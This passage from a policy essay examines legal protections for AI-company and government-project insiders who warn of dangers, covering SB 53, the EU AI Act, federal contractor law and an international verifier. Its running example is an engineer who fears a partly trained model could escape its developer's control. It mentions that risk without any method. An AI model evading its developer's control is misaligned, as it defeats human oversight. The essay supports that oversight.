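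Suppose that 7,000 employees considered the letter and that each judged it independently, with the same spread of errors as in the model from Bostrom and colleagues. If the proposal's value were −1, about 16 per cent, or roughly 1,100 people, would wrongly favour it. If its value were +1, about 5,900 would rightly favour it. On those assumptions, 1,100 signatures would be evidence that the proposal was bad. But if only 1,300 people had seriously considered it, the same number would be a strong endorsement.

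People who don't sign a letter don't necessarily oppose it. Some never see it, and others agree with it but fear for their careers. The 1945 poll of scientists in Chicago was more informative in this respect because it also recorded the votes of people who disagreed with Szilard.

Joint action, such as a mass refusal to work, protects against the unilateralist's curse when nothing can happen until many people agree. It protects less well if those people make the same mistakes. The table shows the chance that twenty insiders take a harmful step worth −1, first if any one of them can take it alone and then if eleven must favour it.

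| Insiders' errors | One person is enough | Eleven must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97% | Less than 0.01% |
| Half the variance shared | 65% | 8% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |

Requiring a majority therefore helps a great deal even when half the variance is shared, and is useless only when everyone makes the same error.

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" probably fall somewhere in between. Many people who work on AI safety know one another and read the same essays, and a person deciding whether to sign may be swayed by friends who already have. But they work for competing companies and have seen different models and test results. Many also own shares that could lose value if development slowed, which gave them a financial reason to disagree with the letter. That reason is weaker because a slowdown might also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

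A merger would remove some of this variety. Everyone would work for the same employer and hear the same official briefings, and compartmentalisation would make it hard for staff to find out who else was worried. A thousand signatures from inside a single project would put more pressure on its leaders than one engineer's complaint, but they might reflect less independent judgement than the same number from several rival companies.

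## Whether law can protect disclosure from a secret project

AI companies can withdraw the promises they make to staff, and so could the leaders of a single project. A law is harder to withdraw, but lawmakers have to choose which disclosures it protects. An engineer who sees a real danger will keep quiet if the law protects too few disclosures, but a law that protects too many could let people publish the project's methods under the name of whistleblowing.

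Suppose an engineer has tested a partly trained model and believes there is a 2 per cent chance that it will escape its developer's control if the training run continues. Her managers have read her report and disagree. The run is legal, which makes her hard to protect, because whistleblower laws are mostly meant for people who catch their employer breaking the law.

### The law for private developers

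At a private company, an insider's rights would depend on where she worked. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives some AI company staff new protections from January 2026. The European Union's AI Act relies on the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to protect people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first US federal whistleblower law specifically for the AI industry.

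| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, with California's general whistleblower law | Employees; for legal dangers, only those responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents | Violations of law; dangers from a "catastrophic risk" | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Court orders, legal costs and probably damages; fines of up to $10,000 |
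| EU AI Act, with the Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances | Vary by country, but include compensation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" | Managers, regulators, the US attorney general, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

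Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That amendment was still waiting for a vote in August. A broader discussion draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on AI whistleblowers.

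#### California's narrow coverage

Under SB 53, the engineer's protection depends partly on her job. Any employee may report a violation of the law, but only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that this probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, though a court might have to decide. If the engineer's job is to make training faster and she notices the danger by accident, she may have no protection.

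The danger must also be a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only some kinds of incident count, including a model evading its developer's control. The statute does not define how likely a "material" risk must be, so the engineer can't know whether a 2 per cent chance is enough. LawAI calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented and worries that it will deter people from reporting. New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of serious danger to even one person.

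Earlier drafts also covered contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press found that amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed them, although contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Two groups that had backed an early draft, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, criticised the final version. The text that FindLaw reproduces requires "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger, so a covered employee can be wrong and still be protected. The Public Press therefore goes too far in describing staff as unprotected before harm occurs unless they accurately predict a catastrophe.

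Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He told the newspaper that if too many people had these protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies, and that companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. His concern resembles the unilateralist's curse. But SB 53 protects reports to managers and public authorities, who are unlikely to pass secrets to a competitor, and exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Gandhi's concern is therefore a better reason to withhold protection from people who publish secrets than to exclude contractors who report confidentially.

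If the company punished the engineer, SB 53 would help her in court. She would have to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This burden of proof could matter in a dispute like the one over the OpenAI dismissals, where the employer and the staff give different reasons for what happened. A judge could also order the company to stop retaliating before the case ended.

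California can fine an employer at most $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 11 minutes. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53, the state's AI law, for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, and expects this to lead to more litigation. LawAI, however, thinks an employee who sued could get damages, presumably under the state's existing employment law.

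According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's SB 53 has inspired similar frontier AI frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York kept its broader general whistleblower law. All these state laws are vulnerable, though, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

#### Turning a danger into a violation

EU law protects many more kinds of people, but they must be reporting a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include losing control of a model. If the engineer reasonably believes that her company has failed to do this, she can report that failure as a breach without showing that the training run itself is illegal. The company might reply that the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the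 market.

The proposed federal law is more direct because it covers dangers that break no law. But as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the employer had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The bill does not define an appropriate response. The engineer's managers could argue that reading her report and rejecting it was appropriate. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase about the employer's response.

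### How dangerous, and how sure

A law that covers dangers that are not illegal has to specify how serious the danger must be and how strongly the employee must believe in it. Most proposals for AI whistleblower laws use "substantial and specific danger" as the standard for seriousness and "reasonable belief" as the standard for the employee's belief.

American courts have applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, because it appears in the law protecting federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep the public safe. To decide whether her warning met that standard, a federal appeals court in 2010 considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Chambers got her job back the following year.

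On those criteria, the AI engineer has a reasonable but uncertain case. Escape could happen soon and be extremely serious, but she thinks it unlikely. A court would probably consider likelihood and severity together, since a 2 per cent risk of a train delay is negligible but the same risk of a reactor meltdown is intolerable. It would also want evidence more specific than a general theory that advanced AI is dangerous, which her test results would help provide.

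A "reasonable belief" standard protects people who make sensible mistakes, because it usually means that someone else with the same information could have reached the same conclusion. Illinois requires only a "good faith" belief, which is easier to meet because an honest belief can be unreasonable. SB 53 uses both standards. Good faith is enough to use a large developer's anonymous reporting channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI warns that if the company worked out who had sent an honest but poorly supported report, the sender might have no claim under the retaliation provision.

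A lenient standard makes sense for confidential reports, and a stricter one for public disclosures because nobody can undo them. The EU directive roughly follows this principle. It lets people go public if they have reported a breach to an authority that failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public interest is in imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal law expressly protects public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to allow it when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This exception would be safer if it covered evidence of the danger but not details that would help someone build the model.

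### Evaluators, contracts and rewards

Some of the people best placed to notice a dangerous model don't work for its developer. The engineer might instead work for an independent evaluator such as METR and test the model under her employer's agreement with the developer. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill would probably not protect her from the developer, because she would be neither its employee nor its contractor. They would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This protection would matter even more in a single project, where outside evaluators would replace some of the scrutiny that competitors now provide.

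Confidentiality agreements can deter employees from making disclosures that the law protects. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures, and the federal bill would stop employees from signing away their rights. But an employee who has signed a broad agreement may not know that part of it is unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to prohibit companies from using such agreements even to discourage reports, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does for reports about securities violations.

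Trade secrets are a separate problem. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret confidentially to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that without limits on this immunity, a company could obtain a rival's algorithms by hiring one of its engineers. But because the immunity covers only reports of suspected violations, it may not help an engineer who reports a legal training run. SB 53 would stop her employer from punishing her for the report, but she might still worry about a trade-secret claim.

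Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 per cent. At that rate, the $1 million maximum fine for other violations of SB 53 would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which is little compensation for someone who, like Daniel Kokotajlo, risks nearly $2 million in shares. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for violating the federal bill. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would produce a reward of $5 million to $15 million at the same rate.

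Such a large reward might tempt people to exaggerate, although they would be paid only if the company was fined. It also wouldn't help the engineer, because a legal training run wouldn't lead to a fine. A government could instead pay for useful safety information, or guarantee the income of someone who lost their job. A guarantee would probably be safer, because it would reduce the financial risk of speaking out without making an alarming report more profitable than a cautious one.

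### A recipient who can act

The engineer may tell California's attorney general about the danger, but LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but lacks clear power to make them change course. No federal agency has established jurisdiction over these risks either. So even if California fully protected the engineer from retaliation, the training run could continue.

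LawAI recommends a designated government office or hotline for AI risks, with experience of handling sensitive information. Employees would not have to guess which official might understand the problem. The office or hotline might also ease companies' concerns about trade secrets, especially if the law protected only reports made to it. But under such a rule, an employee would have no other protected way to report a concern if the office was slow or under political pressure. Protecting reports to Congress as well would reduce that risk.

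To handle the engineer's case, the office would need technical staff who could question her within hours and the power to order a temporary pause. This would resemble the pause authority Hastings-Woodhouse proposes inside a single project, except that the people reviewing the halt would not work for the project. In May 2026, a House subcommittee took a small step in this direction by proposing a programme for reporting AI incidents at the Department of Defense. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026) notes that the proposal includes protected disclosures but leaves other details vague.

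### When the government runs the project

If the US government took over AGI development, SB 53 would become much less useful, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The engineer could therefore lose protection in a federal project if the training run was legal, whereas SB 53 makes the run's legality irrelevant at a private company.

Federal law would partly fill the gap. If the government ran the project through companies such as OpenAI, the engineer might still work for a contractor. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2013 protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. They can report it to a manager, an inspector general, a member of Congress or the official who oversees the contract. A separate section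 gives similar rights to employees of defence contractors.

An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general, who investigates. The agency can then order the contractor to reinstate the employee and pay compensation. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue. As written, the law protects these employees better than SB 53 protects staff at a private AI company, since it doesn't depend on the person's job or a threshold of 50 victims.

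One of two large gaps in current law is that a contractor can defend a reprisal by showing that a federal official with the necessary authority ordered it and left the contractor no discretion. The project's director might well be such an official. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), a bill that the House debated on 30 November 2026 would protect contractor whistleblowers even when a federal employee orders the reprisal. The bill won a voice vote, but the House postponed the recorded vote.

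The 2013 protections also exclude work for intelligence agencies. A separate law forbids retaliation against those agencies' contractors for reporting through approved channels, but the contractors depend mainly on the executive branch to enforce it. The choice of agency would therefore affect thousands of people's rights. Staff would generally have stronger protection if the Department of Energy ran the project, as it does the nuclear weapons laboratories, than if the National Security Agency did.

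#### Policy disagreements and dissent channels

A government employee who used the project's dissent channel might not count as a whistleblower. Federal law generally excludes disagreements about policy decisions that officials have the authority to make, unless the employee reasonably believes that the disclosure shows a substantial and specific danger or one of several kinds of wrongdoing. An objection that the project is moving too fast would probably be a policy disagreement, while an objection that a particular run could let a model escape might reveal such a danger. Many real objections would contain both, and courts haven't settled how the law applies to formal dissent channels.

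The engineer could improve her chances by describing the test results, the harm she expects and how soon it might happen. Congress could remove the uncertainty by protecting every good-faith use of an approved channel, even for a policy disagreement. The risk would be low because objections would stay inside the project and its leaders could still reject them.

#### Classified warnings

Classification narrows the choice of recipients. Chambers could talk to a newspaper because what she revealed wasn't classified, but an employee with a classified warning generally has to take it to an inspector general or another official whom the law permits to receive it. Congress also has a role. Under a 1998 law, intelligence employees and contractors can send Congress an "urgent concern" in these steps:

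1. The person reports the concern to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
2. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general doesn't pass the concern on accurately, the person may contact the committees directly, after giving notice and following the agency's instructions on how to do so securely.

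The definition of an urgent concern includes serious problems in an intelligence activity, but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". The project's lawyers could describe the engineer's 2 per cent estimate as such a difference. The executive branch has interpreted the law narrowly before. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence initially withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the definition.

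The engineer's employer could also remove her security clearance, which would end her work on a classified project without a formal dismissal. The law forbids this in retaliation, but courts have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since a Supreme Court decision in 1988. She would mostly have to appeal within the executive branch, possibly to an inspector general whom the President could replace.

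Confidentiality rules may also become stricter. Wagner (2026) reports in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding non-disclosure agreements at federal agencies. Virginia Democrats responded with a bill to strengthen whistleblowers' rights against such agreements.

Insiders in a European government project would face similar gaps in protection. The Whistleblower Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

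### A public-interest defence

If every official recipient failed her, the engineer might consider giving a classified test report to a newspaper. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass national defence information to someone who isn't entitled to it, with up to ten years in prison for each offence. Like Snowden, she would have no public-interest defence. When Daniel Ellsberg tried to explain at his trial why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the judge stopped him. The judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, so there was no verdict.

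In 2014 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler proposed a defence for people who reasonably believe they are exposing a serious violation of the law or failure of the system. They would have to take care to limit harm, and to use a channel likely to inform the public. The failure wouldn't have to be illegal, so the engineer might qualify if she gave a journalist the test results but withheld the training methods.

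Canada already has a narrower defence for people permanently bound to secrecy. It covers someone who reveals a crime by officials, if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. The person must normally have tried official channels first, unless the disclosure is meant to prevent death or serious injury. This defence would not protect the engineer, because her project hasn't committed a crime.

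#### Does tolerated leaking already do the job?

One argument against changing the law is that the government already tolerates most leaks. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the legal scholar David Pozen points out that officials constantly condemn leaks but seldom prosecute the leakers, and argues that this benefits the executive branch. Officials leak to promote policies and test public reactions. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, reporters would recognise the remaining ones as authorised and trust them less. Some leaking also reassures Congress and the public that they would hear about the worst abuses, which makes them more willing to accept secrecy.

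On this view, a formal defence for leakers could upset a system that already lets valuable information out. It might encourage reckless leaks, and the government might respond by sharing its secrets with fewer people. But tolerance of leaks mainly helps senior officials, who have powerful friends and know what the leadership wants published. An engineer who embarrassed the AGI project would have neither advantage. She might be one of only a dozen suspects, and the leaders she had criticised would influence whether she was prosecuted.

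Judging by the model from Bostrom and colleagues, the value of a legal defence depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose a new defence makes people less afraid of prison, so that each insider's bar for leaking falls from 1 to 0.5. The table shows how the chance of a leak would change if people's errors were independent.

| People who know | Harmful leak worth −1 | Good leak worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
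| 1 | Rises from 2% to 7% | Rises from 50% to 69% |
| 20 | Rises from 37% to 75% | Stays above 99% |

A defence therefore helps much more when one person knows than when twenty do. Compartmentalisation makes each person's view less reliable, but it also creates the small groups in which a defence helps most.

A jury could consider the engineer's case only after the newspaper had published, and even a justified leaker would risk a trial and possibly prison. A legal defence for leaking therefore makes most sense as a last resort. Requiring people to try an official channel first would also give leaders a reason to keep that channel working, because blocking it would strengthen a leaker's defence.

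### A joint international project

Even this limited protection could disappear if several countries ran the project together. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so CERN staff, for example, take employment disputes to an administrative tribunal in Geneva. The engineer might have no right to sue the project in any country, and her own government could still prosecute her for giving its secrets to another member country.

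The founding treaty could name a recipient everyone may speak to. Researchers who study how to verify international AI agreements have proposed that staff make confidential visits to a building controlled by a verifier, an organisation or foreign government that checks whether the project obeys the rules. If everyone with relevant knowledge had to go regularly, the engineer's visit would not reveal whether she had reported a danger. She wouldn't need to contact a journalist or take a document home.

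The visits would also make a hidden violation harder to organise. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. With only 20 people, the chance falls to 33 per cent, so a government planning to cheat would tell as few people as possible. It might also choose people with families it could threaten. The verifier would need to check independently that everyone who worked on the largest computers was on the list of visitors.

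The member states would worry that engineers might reveal how the models work. Searching visitors would keep out documents and recording devices, but an expert visitor could still remember an algorithm. The verifier could limit its questions to safety and compliance, and use staff from several countries so that no single government controlled the interviews. Some risk would remain, particularly if the verifier was a rival power with its own AGI programme.

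The engineer's warning would be useful only if the treaty covered it. A verifier that could act only on violations would have to ignore a permitted training run, however dangerous she thought it was. The treaty could let the verifier order a technical review of any credible report of serious danger, with a short pause during the review. She could then describe her 2 per cent estimate to people who could inspect the model. If she was wrong, the project would lose some training time and its rivals would learn nothing.
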